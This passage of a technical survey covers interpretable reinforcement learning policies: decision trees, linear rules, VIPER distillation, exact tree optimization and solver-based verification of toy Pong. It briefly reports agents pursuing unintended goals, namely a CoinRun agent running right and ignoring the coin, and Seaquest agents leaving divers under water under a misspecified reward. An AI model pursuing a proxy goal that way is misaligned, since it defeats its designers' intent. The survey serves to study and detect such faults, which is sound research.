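# Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Policies: Verification, Misalignment Detection and Feature Importance

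## Interpretable policies and the three uses claimed for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. In most current work that rule is a neural network, and a person cannot tell from the network's numbers how the agent will behave. An interpretable policy does the same job in a form that a person can follow, such as a small decision tree, a short program or a few linear formulas. Researchers who build such policies commonly claim that they can be used to prove that an agent has some property, to find out that it learned the wrong thing, and to see which inputs drive its actions.

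### The basic terms, in one small game

In cart-pole, a simple balancing game, a pole is hinged on a cart, and the agent tries to keep it from falling using two actions, pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) uses a version in which the agent earns a reward of one point for every time step the pole stays up, and the game ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. The sum of the rewards is the return. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. With the typical γ of 0.99, a point a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 now. The policy, written π, maps a state s to an action π(s), and the goal of training is to find the policy with the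 highest expected return.

Two more quantities come up throughout the literature. The value V(s) is the return to expect from state s onward if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a now, whatever its policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterward:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)], and V(s) = Q(s,π(s)).

Here R(s,a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. When the pole is upright and still, the two pushes have nearly equal action values, because the next push can undo a mistake. When the pole is tipping fast to the right, a push to the left may lose the game, so the two values differ greatly.

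Vos and Verwer's standard network for such tasks has two layers of 64 units, which gives about 4,600 adjustable numbers for cart-pole. Each of the four inputs feeds every unit of the first layer, and each of those feeds every unit of the second, so no single number stands for anything like "the pole leans left". A person could work out the network's action in a given state by hand, but this would take several thousand multiplications and the result would apply only to that state.

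### Forms a person can read

The simplest readable form is a linear rule, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and takes the action with the highest score. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the scores are:

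- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car rolling right at v = 0.03 gets scores of about −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the policy pushes right. With the velocity reversed, the scores become 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, and the policy pushes left. A person can work out by hand in a few minutes that the policy's strategy is to push the car in the direction it is already rolling.

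A decision tree picks its action by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. In an axis-aligned tree each test compares one input with one threshold. The smallest useful tree has three nodes, one test and two leaves, and for cart-pole it could look like this (the test is only an illustration):

```
if angular velocity of the pole < 0:    # rotating to the left
    push left
else:
    push right
```

A tree of that size can be enough. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, got a perfect score with three nodes in a version of cart-pole where the cart must also travel to the right. Vos and Verwer show a tree with three tests and four leaves, and describe its four paths in words. The tree pushes left if the pole leans left and is rotating left, pushes right if it leans right and is rotating right, and pushes toward the side on which the pole leans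 if lean and rotation disagree. In this description, all four paths push toward the side on which the pole leans, so a single test of the angle would be enough. Anything the other tests add must therefore come from their exact thresholds, which the description omits, so even for a tree this small it does not fully specify the policy.

Oblique trees allow a test to combine inputs. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) let a test use the difference between two inputs, such as the player's current and previous positions, which gives its speed. An axis-aligned tree, which tests one input at a time, can only approximate such a slanted boundary in steps. In their experiments on Atari games, no axis-aligned tree came close to the neural network it imitated.

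Programs are the least restrictive class. Any tree becomes a program once someone writes its tests as if-else statements, and a program can also hold arithmetic or loops. Writing a policy as a program does not guarantee that it is easy to understand. Kohler and colleagues turned a human expert's fertilizer schedule for maize into a program of five tests that reproduces all of the expert's actions. The schedule is a timetable of three amounts, 27, 35 and 54, applied 39, 45 and 80 days after seeding. The program selects those amounts using tests such as whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5. Most people would prefer the timetable, although both are explicit.

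*Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) stresses that all of this requires meaningful inputs. A test on the brightness of one pixel is easy to carry out but uninformative. For video games, researchers therefore usually replace the screen image with an object-centric state, a list of the objects on screen with their positions and other properties. Somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and if it omits the oxygen gauge in a submarine game, a policy that sees only the list cannot react to low oxygen.

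### Distilling a policy or training it directly

There are two ways to get a readable policy. Distillation records the actions that a trained neural network, called the expert, takes in many states, then fits a simpler policy to those records. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, works this way. Direct training optimizes the readable policy for reward without an expert.

Trees are hard to train directly because the usual method adjusts each parameter in the direction that improves the return, but a tree's output jumps at each threshold, so there is no slope to follow. Some researchers train a "soft" tree that takes every branch to some degree and then harden it, which often lowers performance considerably. This drop between the trained policy and the one people read is the information loss. Vos and Verwer's algorithm, DTPO, keeps the tree hard throughout training. It starts with a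 single leaf that gives every action equal probability. In each of 1,500 rounds, it plays 10,000 steps, calculates how the action probabilities in the visited states should change to raise the return, and fits a new tree to the changed probabilities. It also restricts each leaf to its most likely action and keeps the best tree it found.

Neither imitating an expert nor optimizing the policy directly works best on every task. Vos and Verwer compared VIPER, which imitates, with DTPO, which optimizes directly, using trees of at most 16 leaves. On a navigation task where VIPER's expert scored 0, VIPER also scored 0, while DTPO reached 49.3. On a large slippery maze, VIPER reached 0.62 and DTPO only 0.15. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) compared the two approaches for short equations and favored direct optimization,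 because equations evolved to maximize return on a learned model of the system did better than equations evolved to imitate a network.

The choice of route also affects what a reader can conclude, because distillation produces a second policy, and inspecting the tree directly establishes facts only about the tree. If the network stays in use, those findings apply to it only to the extent that the two policies agree. Even when average fidelity (the share of states in which they choose the same action) is high, they can still disagree in the states that matter.

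Reading a policy also differs from explaining a black box afterward. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts other useful information without necessarily showing the mechanism. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect an output, is a post-hoc explanation. Lipton warns that such a map holds only locally and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different one. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add that these maps mark an input as important without showing why. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for using models that are interpretable from the start when the stakes are high, but acknowledges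 that no single definition of interpretability fits every domain.

### Simulatability

Readable policies are supposed to offer what Lipton calls simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He notes that for trees, this can refer to the work needed to follow a single decision or to the size of the whole model. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs ten tests to pick an action, but anyone who wants to know everything it might do has to read all 1,023 of its tests.

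A questionnaire in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) showed people a cart-pole tree and asked which action it takes when the pole velocity is 0.1, the pole angle −0.2 and the cart position 0.3. A person can answer this by following one path through the tree. The questionnaire also asked whether the tree is symmetric between left and right, which requires looking at the whole tree. More recent definitions tend to combine calculating an output with inspecting the whole model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines a model as simulatable if a human can inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output.

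The distinction matters because the three uses depend on different senses of interpretability. A reader needs only a short path to check why an agent did something odd at one moment, but has to read the whole policy to be confident that the agent never relies on some input. Lipton concludes that no model class is inherently interpretable, since a deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact network.

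Distilled trees are often still too large to understand, so in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) prune them step by step, checking the return as they go. One cart-pole tree went from eight leaves to six without loss. A tree for a harder task, landing a spacecraft, shrank from 1,024 leaves to 32, while its average reward fell from about 237 to 206, with a spread of around 90 either way. They use leaf count as a proxy for readability and acknowledge that user studies are still missing. There is little evidence from human readers. In their paper on editable programs, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate several kinds of policy for Pong, and their own programs scored highest. Such ratings measure how readable a policy seems to people, which may differ from whether they can predict its actions.

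### What the three uses mean

Verification is a mathematical proof that a policy has a stated property in every state covered, within a stated model of the environment. For the spacecraft, Kohler and colleagues give the example of asking whether the policy fires the engine toward the ground in any state where the lander is close to the ground. A solver either finds such a state, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists, whereas test flights could check only a sample of these states. Trees suit this work because each leaf corresponds to a short list of inequalities on the inputs. This example concerns only the policy. Proving that the lander never crashes also requires equations for how it moves, and the proof is only as reliable as those equations.

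*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent, in conditions unlike its training, keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The paper's best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, but in every training level an agent that simply went right earned the same reward as one that sought the coin.

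The score is a poor way to detect this fault. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, so it probably picked up most of those coins by accident. The behavior was also ambiguous, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to establish that the agent was moving right rather than heading for the wall. More varied training greatly improved the result, even when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible return is more robust than training on random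 ones, though it does not always eliminate the problem.

The other way is reward misspecification, where the reward encourages behavior that its designer did not want and the agent learns that behavior. According to the manual of the Atari game Seaquest, the player should rescue divers, but the agent is rewarded for killing enemies and not for bringing divers home. Kohler and colleagues found that both the neural expert and the program distilled from it left the collected divers under water. They added one line at the top of the program that makes the agent go up when it has a diver, and the share of cases in which it saved at least one rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The program's readable form made the repair easy but was hardly needed for the diagnosis, since anyone could compare the manual with the scoring rule.

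Writers on interpretable policies use "misalignment" for both goal misgeneralization and misspecified rewards. Delfosse and colleagues reserve "goal misalignment" for the first, as with a Pong agent that followed its opponent instead of the ball, and list ill-defined objectives as a separate problem. Kohler and colleagues, in the paper on editable programs, describe correcting misalignments in both Pong and Seaquest. Varied training can separate the intended goal from a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. It does not fix a bad reward, and may make the agent better at collecting it. In tests, a misgeneralizing agent loses reward when conditions change, whereas an agent with a misspecified reward can score well in all conditions and still do the wrong thing.

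Feature importance measures how much an input contributes to a policy's actions or performance. In a linear rule, it depends on each input's range as well as its weight. The Mountain Car formula for pushing left gives velocity a weight of 30.8 and position a weight of 0.97, a ratio of about 32 to 1. But velocity only ranges from −0.07 to 0.07, while position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6. Over those ranges, velocity can change the score by about 4.3 and position by about 1.7, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. Lipton makes the related point that the apparent link between vaccination and flu risk can change sign depending on whether the model also includes age and immune status.

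### Where the grouping comes from

The introduction to the 2025 evaluation paper by Kohler and colleagues lists all three uses in one sentence. It cites Bastani and colleagues for verification, Delfosse and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Marton and colleagues for detecting misalignment, and three 2024 papers, by Wabartha and Pineau, Alver and Precup, and Acero and Li, for feature importance. The sentence motivates a paper on a different subject, how to measure interpretability without human readers, and includes no argument that readability was responsible for the results in each of the six cited papers.

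So the question for each case is what reading the policy showed that testing would not have. In CoinRun, the agent was a neural network that took pixels as input, and moving a coin exposed its fault without anyone reading the network. A readable policy would deserve credit in a case like that only if someone found the fault by reading before running the test that exposes it, or if reading settled something the test left open, such as whether the agent was going right or going to the wall.

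## VIPER: turning a neural network into a small decision tree

Kohler and colleagues cite Bastani and colleagues as their example of verification. Bastani and colleagues used an algorithm called VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy ExtRaction) to distill neural networks into decision trees, then proved properties of the trees. A small tree cannot reproduce every choice a network makes, so most of the algorithm deals with which choices the tree should get right. VIPER builds on imitation learning, where a policy learns from an expert's actions instead of from rewards.

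### Copying an expert, and what goes wrong

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which fits a classifier to the expert's recorded states and actions. When the classifier acts, its own actions determine which states come next, and one mistake may lead it to a state that the expert never visits. The recorded data contain no example of what to do there, so more mistakes are likely.

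*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how bad this can get. Suppose the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits, and a policy can lose at most one point per time step. Over T steps, the clone can then lose up to T²ε points more than the expert, because each step carries a chance ε of a mistake and one mistake can spoil all the steps that remain. With T = 200 and an error rate of 0.1%, the possible extra loss is 40 points, even though the clone would make only 0.2 mistakes on average in 200 of the expert's states.

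Ross and colleagues saw this happen in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A controller that learned to steer from a person's laps kept falling off, no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so its runs never included standing right next to one.

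Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which starts by cloning the expert. It then lets the clone play, asks the expert which action it would have taken in each state the clone reached, adds these answers to the earlier data, fits a new policy to all of it and repeats. In the kart game, after 15 rounds of about one lap each, the policy never fell off the track. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert has to keep correcting the learner in whatever states the learner visits. This is demanding for a person, but a neural network can easily label any number of states, so DAgger is well suited to distillation. When Kohler and colleagues distilled roughly 40,000 policies for their 2025 evaluation, cloning did clearly worse than DAgger on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

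DAgger replaces the bound T²ε with uTε, plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in states that the learned policies visit. The factor u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But in cart-pole, one wrong push at a critical moment can drop the pole and lose every remaining point. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

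### Weighting states by what a mistake can cost

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues noticed that a trained network often supplies more than an action. Many networks also estimate the action values Q(s,a), from which one can tell how much a mistake would matter. If the tree's policy is π, its loss in state s is

V(s) − Q(s,π(s)),

where V and Q are the expert's values. This is the return that the agent gives up by taking the tree's action once and then handing control back to the expert. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, added up along the tree's own runs, equal on average the whole difference in return between the expert and the tree. A tree that minimized the sum would therefore be the best tree of its size.

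This loss is hard to minimize directly, so VIPER uses an upper bound on it that does not depend on the tree. It gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a),

with the minimum over all actions a, which is the cost of the worst action available there. Suppose the expert's Q-values are 10 and 9.8 in one state, and 10 and 0 in another. The weights are 0.2 and 10, so VIPER draws the critical state 50 times as often when it assembles training data. If the data contain 980 states of the harmless kind and 20 of the critical kind, a tree that gets only the harmless ones right is 98% accurate. After resampling, the critical states make up about half the data, and the same tree is wrong about half the time.

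With more than two actions, the weight can overstate how many points a mistake would lose. A state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0 also gets a weight of 10, even if the tree's only mistake there is to choose the second action, which loses 0.1. Some networks have no Q-values because their training adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then measures how much more likely the network is to choose its most probable action than its least probable one, which may or may not reflect how many points a mistake would lose.

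The full procedure is a loop:

1. Play a number of games with the current policy. In the first round this is the expert, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label every visited state with the action the expert would take.
3. Add the labeled states to the pool from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new dataset from the pool, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a tree to that dataset with CART, a standard algorithm that picks the single test that best separates the actions, splits the data by it, and does the same again on each side.
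6. After the last round, compare all the trees in validation and keep the best.

Bastani and colleagues use the name Q-DAgger for their general method, which is DAgger with a weighted loss. VIPER is the version for trees, and it resamples the data so that CART needs no changes. For Atari Pong, they ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

### What the performance bound covers

For Q-DAgger, Bastani and colleagues prove that with high probability at least one of the policies from the loop satisfies

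return of the policy ≥ return of the expert − Tε − a small remainder,

where ε is the weighted training error. The factor u has disappeared from the formula, but only because the weights inside ε now do its work. Take a 200-step game in which the worst mistake costs all 200 points, and a policy that errs in 1% of states. DAgger's bound allows a loss of 200 · 200 · 0.01 = 400 points, which is more than the game is worth. If all the errors fall in states with a weight of at most 0.2, the weighted error is at most 0.002 and the new bound allows a loss of only 0.4. If they all fall in states with a weight of 200, it allows 400 again. The theorem also requires a number of rounds on the order of T² times the square of the largest weight. In this game that would be more than a billion, so the bound is better read as an argument for weighting than as a forecast for any real run.

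*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which distills networks into lists of logical rules, shows how much difference such weighting can make. On a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, small enough for exact calculation, a bound that assumes the worst for every disagreement with the network was useless. Using the actual loss from each disagreement instead made the bound tighter by a median factor of about 13,700.

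Bastani and colleagues also construct a small decision problem in which counting mistakes picks the wrong policy. In one instance, an agent has 30 time steps in a corridor with squares numbered from −9 to 9, starting at 0. The right end gives a reward of 29.5. At −8, a side door leads down to a reward of 30, while −9 gives nothing. The expert walks left and takes the door. A policy that always goes left agrees with the expert on nine of the ten squares it visits, but it misses the door and scores 0. A policy that always goes right scores 29.5, despite disagreeing with the expert on nine of its ten squares. The exact loss ranks the two policies correctly because the expert could still turn back from any square up to 8, so only the final step to the right adds to the loss, by half a point.

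The example supports the exact loss, but VIPER resamples by the weight, which does not help in this problem. Under the paper's rules, choosing an unavailable action ends the game. Every square from −8 to 8 therefore has an action that loses the full 30 points, so all of these squares get the same weight, and always going left looks better again. Resampling can correct a plain count of mistakes only where states differ in how much reward their worst action loses.

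A larger gap is that the theorem doesn't cover decision trees. DAgger's guarantee, and therefore Q-DAgger's, requires a loss that is convex in the policy's parameters, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck. With such a loss, refitting the policy to all the data so far does nearly as well over many rounds as the best single policy in hindsight. A tree's loss isn't convex, because it jumps whenever a threshold passes one of the recorded states. CART also never revises an early test, so it may miss the best tree even for a fixed dataset. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm with the required guarantee exists for trees, and they use the refitting loop as a heuristic.

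So nothing guarantees in advance that a VIPER tree will earn nearly as much reward as its expert. "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" had to show that its tree did by having it play games. The properties the paper later proved still hold, since those proofs analyze the finished tree and do not depend on how it was produced.

### How large the trees are

For Atari Pong, the expert was a deep Q-network, which plays from the screen image and wins every game 21 to 0. The tree instead received the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of the player's paddle. Bastani and colleagues trained trees of different depths with VIPER and with plain DAgger, and looked for the smallest tree that reached each score, defined as the player's points minus the opponent's.

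| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees were between 4 and 27 times smaller. Raising the score from 20 to a perfect 21 took six times as many nodes. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot that needs continuous amounts of force instead of a choice among a few actions. On this task, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, about 96% of the network's 4,189.

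A person can follow a single decision in one of these trees but cannot grasp the whole tree at once. If the 769-node tree is reasonably balanced, each decision takes eight or nine tests, but checking whether the tree ever moves the paddle away from an approaching ball would mean going through all 385 leaves. A solver can do this in seconds, but a person could not keep all the leaves in mind. The half-cheetah tree has almost 4,900 leaves.

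Bastani and colleagues chose trees for verification and distinguished their work from earlier research that aimed at interpretability. In their paper on editable programs, Kohler and colleagues say that one can always compute the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that deep trees are not simulatable. So when the introduction to the 2025 evaluation lists VIPER among the successes of interpretability, the claim rests more on a tree's regular structure, which a solver can use, than on people's ability to read it.

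Researchers who want readable trees usually limit their depth. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which extends VIPER to several agents acting at once, allows a depth of at most 6. A full tree of that depth has 127 nodes, the size at which VIPER scored 20 in Pong. By that standard, VIPER produced a readable tree that won nearly every point, though the perfect score reported in the VIPER paper came from a different tree.

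### Whether the weights help in small trees

Later comparisons with trees small enough to read have mostly not found VIPER's advantage. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared VIPER with a simpler distillation that follows DAgger and leaves out the weights. Each entry below is the average of 25 test games, and higher scores are better. In Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing itself upward.

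| Task | Simple, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 5 | Simple, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 446 | 457 | 476 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −97 | −77 | −75 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −197 | −200 | −150 | −169 | 241 |

VIPER leads by 20 points on Acrobot at depth 5 and trails by 19 on the lander at depth 8. Elsewhere the two methods are close. On the lander, both differ from the network by far more than they differ from each other. The cart-pole row also qualifies VIPER's perfect score with three nodes. Marton and colleagues point out that this score comes from an easier version of the game, which stops after 200 steps, while theirs runs for 500.

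Kohler and colleagues repeated the Pong comparison on the original Atari game, and trees of equal size did about equally well with and without the weights. They offer three possible reasons why this contradicts the result of Bastani and colleagues. The expert's Q-values may have been poor estimates, their own trees could test differences between two inputs, and they limited the number of leaves, whereas the VIPER paper limited depth. The last difference could matter a good deal. A depth limit doesn't directly penalize extra leaves, so a DAgger tree can use hundreds of them on states where the choice of action makes no difference. A limit on leaves prevents this.

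The evidence is mixed. In their 2025 evaluation, Kohler and colleagues found that Q-DAgger was the best imitation method on Atari games with object-centric states, but they had only about 400 policies for those games, against 35,000 for simple control tasks. Milani and colleagues compared a multi-agent version of VIPER with trees that cloned the expert. In a game where two defenders guard two targets against an intruder, VIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of games against a range of opponents, compared with 24% for the cloned defenders. The intruders did equally well with either method. The cloned trees used neither the weights nor DAgger's loop, so the loop alone could explain the defenders' advantage. Together, these results give good reason to collect data from the tree's own games. The case for the weights is weaker and rests largely on one version of Pong and on trees too large to read.

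### Trees optimized exactly

A small VIPER tree may score badly either because no tree of that size can do better or because VIPER missed a better one. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) present OMDT, a method that searches for the best tree of a given size and can prove that it has found it. OMDT can therefore often show which explanation is correct.

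OMDT formulates the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For every state and action, one variable represents how often the agent takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The solver chooses these frequencies to maximize total reward. They must be possible under the environment's rules, so the agent leaves each state as often as it starts or arrives there. They must also come from a tree with exactly one test per node and one action per leaf, so any action the tree does not select has frequency zero. As it runs, the solver tracks the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the reward possible with any tree. It has proved the tree optimal once the tree's reward equals that limit.

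Vos and Verwer compared VIPER with OMDT on 13 small problems, using trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves. VIPER learned from a perfect expert with exact Q-values. After two hours, OMDT did better on eight problems, VIPER did better on two, and they tied on three. OMDT proved its tree optimal for that depth on seven of the 13.

The proofs let us separate the loss caused by keeping the tree small from the loss caused by the way VIPER searches for one. In Frozenlake, the agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. On a 4 by 4 grid, VIPER scored 0.67 and the best possible tree scored 0.96. Of VIPER's 0.33 shortfall from a perfect score of 1, 0.04 comes from the limit on tree size and 0.29 from VIPER's search. Part of such a shortfall can come from CART, which chooses one test at a time. Algorithms of this kind struggle with the XOR function, and on a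 problem built around it, VIPER scored 0.34 and OMDT scored 1.

Imitation itself causes the rest. On a 12 by 12 grid, VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT 0.68. The expert's route often passes through the right side of the grid, and VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the expert's moves there. The finished tree never reached that side, and it had too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left side, where it went instead. More rounds would not necessarily fix this, because the expert's labels and Q-values reflect how good a move is when the expert also makes every later move. They can therefore favor a move that begins an intricate route, which is a bad move for a tree that cannot finish the route. The same problem occurs in the corridor, where an agent that can recognize the door should go left but a tree with a single leaf should go right.

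Exact copying can also make a policy much larger than its task requires. In a problem where a robot has to cross a three-dimensional grid, a tree needed 68 tests to reproduce the optimal policy in every state. OMDT found a tree with seven tests that earned the same return. Vos and Verwer report that in eight of the 13 problems, seven tests were enough to come close to the best policy of any size. These results are more encouraging for someone who has to read the tree than those from Pong. The smallest Pong tree had 31 nodes, about twice as many as a full tree of depth 3, which has seven tests, and it only drew level with its opponent.

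These problems are tiny, though. OMDT needs a complete table of what every action does in every state, and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The largest of the 13 problems, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, has 2,424 states. On it, OMDT scored only 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER scored 0.80 in about 20 seconds. VIPER needs only an expert and a simulator, so it can handle Pong or a running robot, where nobody could write out such a table. DTPO, the later algorithm by Vos and Verwer that optimizes a tree directly for reward, also works from a simulator, but unlike OMDT it doesn't prove that no better tree exists.

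## What was proved about the trees: toy Pong, cart-pole and Atari Pong

Proving how a tree behaves over time requires equations for the rules of the environment. Bastani and colleagues could write these equations for two simple systems, cart-pole and a reduced version of Pong. They had none for Atari Pong, so they checked a more limited property that depends only on the tree.

### From a tree to a formula

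Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a box of states. With ω for the pole's angular velocity and a for the action, −1 for left and 1 for right, the earlier one-test tree for cart-pole becomes

(ω < 0 ⇒ a = −1) and (ω ≥ 0 ⇒ a = 1),

where ⇒ means "implies". A larger tree gives one implication per leaf, with all the tests on the path to that leaf on the left-hand side. The translation is exact, so whatever holds for the formula holds for the tree.

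Bastani and colleagues used Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, for the proofs on toy Pong and for cart-pole safety. Given a formula with unknowns, an SMT solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. A policy is proved safe when the solver shows that there is no counterexample, which here would be a start and a run that obey all the rules and end badly. The solver is certain to reach one of the two answers when the formula contains only linear expressions in real numbers, as *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) explains for models of ground movement. This guarantee does not limit how long the solver takes.

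The environment must fit the same format, so its dynamics must be piecewise linear. This means the states fall into regions with flat borders, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. For example, a ball moves by its velocity at every step, and one component of that velocity changes sign when the ball hits a wall. Adding a tree keeps the system piecewise linear because the tree only divides the regions into smaller ones. Covering many steps requires a copy of the rules for each step, with separate variables for the state at each one.

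### Toy Pong: a fault that test games missed

In the reduced game, a wall replaces the opponent. At each step the player moves a paddle left or right along the bottom of the screen or keeps it still, and the game ends when the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. The state has five numbers: the ball's horizontal position x and height y, its velocities v_x and v_y, and the paddle's position x_p. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high. The ball moves at most 2 units per step in each direction and always more than 1 unit vertically. The paddle reaches 4 units to either side of its center, so the player loses if y = 0 and the distance between x and x_p is 4 or more.

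Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network for this game, with 600 neurons according to their slides. It reached the maximum of 250 time steps in all 50 test games. The tree that VIPER extracted had 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves) and also played perfectly. Fifty games without a loss don't rule out occasional losses, because a policy that loses one game in a hundred still has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 games without losing.

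Never losing is a property over unlimited time, but a formula can cover only a finite number of steps. Bastani and colleagues therefore proved an invariant: whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen, it must return there within 40 steps, the time a ball moving 1 unit per step needs to travel from the top to the bottom and back. If this always holds, each return guarantees another, so the player never loses.

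Let s_t be the state after t steps and Y₀ the set of states with the ball in the upper half. Let S₁ to S_k be the regions of the combined system, and β_i the coefficients of the linear rule in region i. The rules for step t are

φ_t = for every region i: s_{t−1} ∈ S_i ⇒ s_t = β_i · s_{t−1},

and the property to be proved is

ψ = (φ₁ and … and φ₄₀ and s₀ ∈ Y₀) ⇒ (s₁ ∈ Y₀ or … or s₄₀ ∈ Y₀).

Z3 receives the negation:

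¬ψ = φ₁ and … and φ₄₀ and s₀ ∈ Y₀ and s₁ ∉ Y₀ and … and s₄₀ ∉ Y₀.

A solution to this formula is a game in which the ball starts in the upper half and does not come back in time. With 16 leaves and 40 steps, there are more than 10⁴⁸ sequences of leaves, but the solver does not have to check each one. Once it shows that a combination of early steps is impossible, it can discard every sequence containing that combination.

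Bastani and colleagues' paper prints the rules with "or" between the regions, where the version above has "for every". A conference reviewer noticed this, as did a programmer who later rebuilt the toy Pong proof. Each region's rule is an implication, which is automatically true when the state is outside that region, so with "or" the rules would let the ball jump anywhere. The solver would then always find a supposed counterexample, and no proof could succeed. Since Bastani and colleagues did obtain proofs, the mistake must be confined to the printed formula. The programmer's check, written in under 300 lines of code, took about 38 seconds on a considerably larger tree.

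For the 31-node tree, Z3 found a real counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this game by hand and found a region of states in which the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in those states. As a separate repair, they left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. When they reran the check after each repair, Z3 proved that no counterexample remained. All of these checks took just under 5 seconds.

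Only the added test corrects the policy. The longer paddle makes the game easier, but the unrepaired tree still loses the original game. Another reviewer asked why changing the paddle would be better than changing the policy. An engineer who is still designing a machine might be able to change the machine instead, but doing so would not show that the policy was sound.

The solver found the fault, which test games had missed, without anyone reading the tree. Reading the tree helped with the repair, because a person could follow the failing game through it, see which action was wrong and override that action without retraining. Someone could also put a similar override in front of a neural network, but checking the repaired policy would then require a solver that can handle the network.

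The step from 40 time steps to "never loses" works only if the invariant holds for every paddle position that can occur while the ball is in the upper half. The printed condition restricts only the ball, so it includes the case where the ball is at half height by the right edge, falling straight down at 2 units per step, and the paddle is at the left edge. The paddle then has five steps to move more than 26 units, and the paper does not give its speed. The programmer who rebuilt the proof calculated that the paddle needs a speed of at least 1.5 to win from a ball served at the center. At that speed, no policy could get the paddle from the far corner to the ball in time. Either the original paddle was much faster, or Z3 checked a narrower set of starting states. If the set was narrower, "never loses" also requires a proof that the paddle is back within that set each time the ball returns.

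### Cart-pole: safe for ten steps

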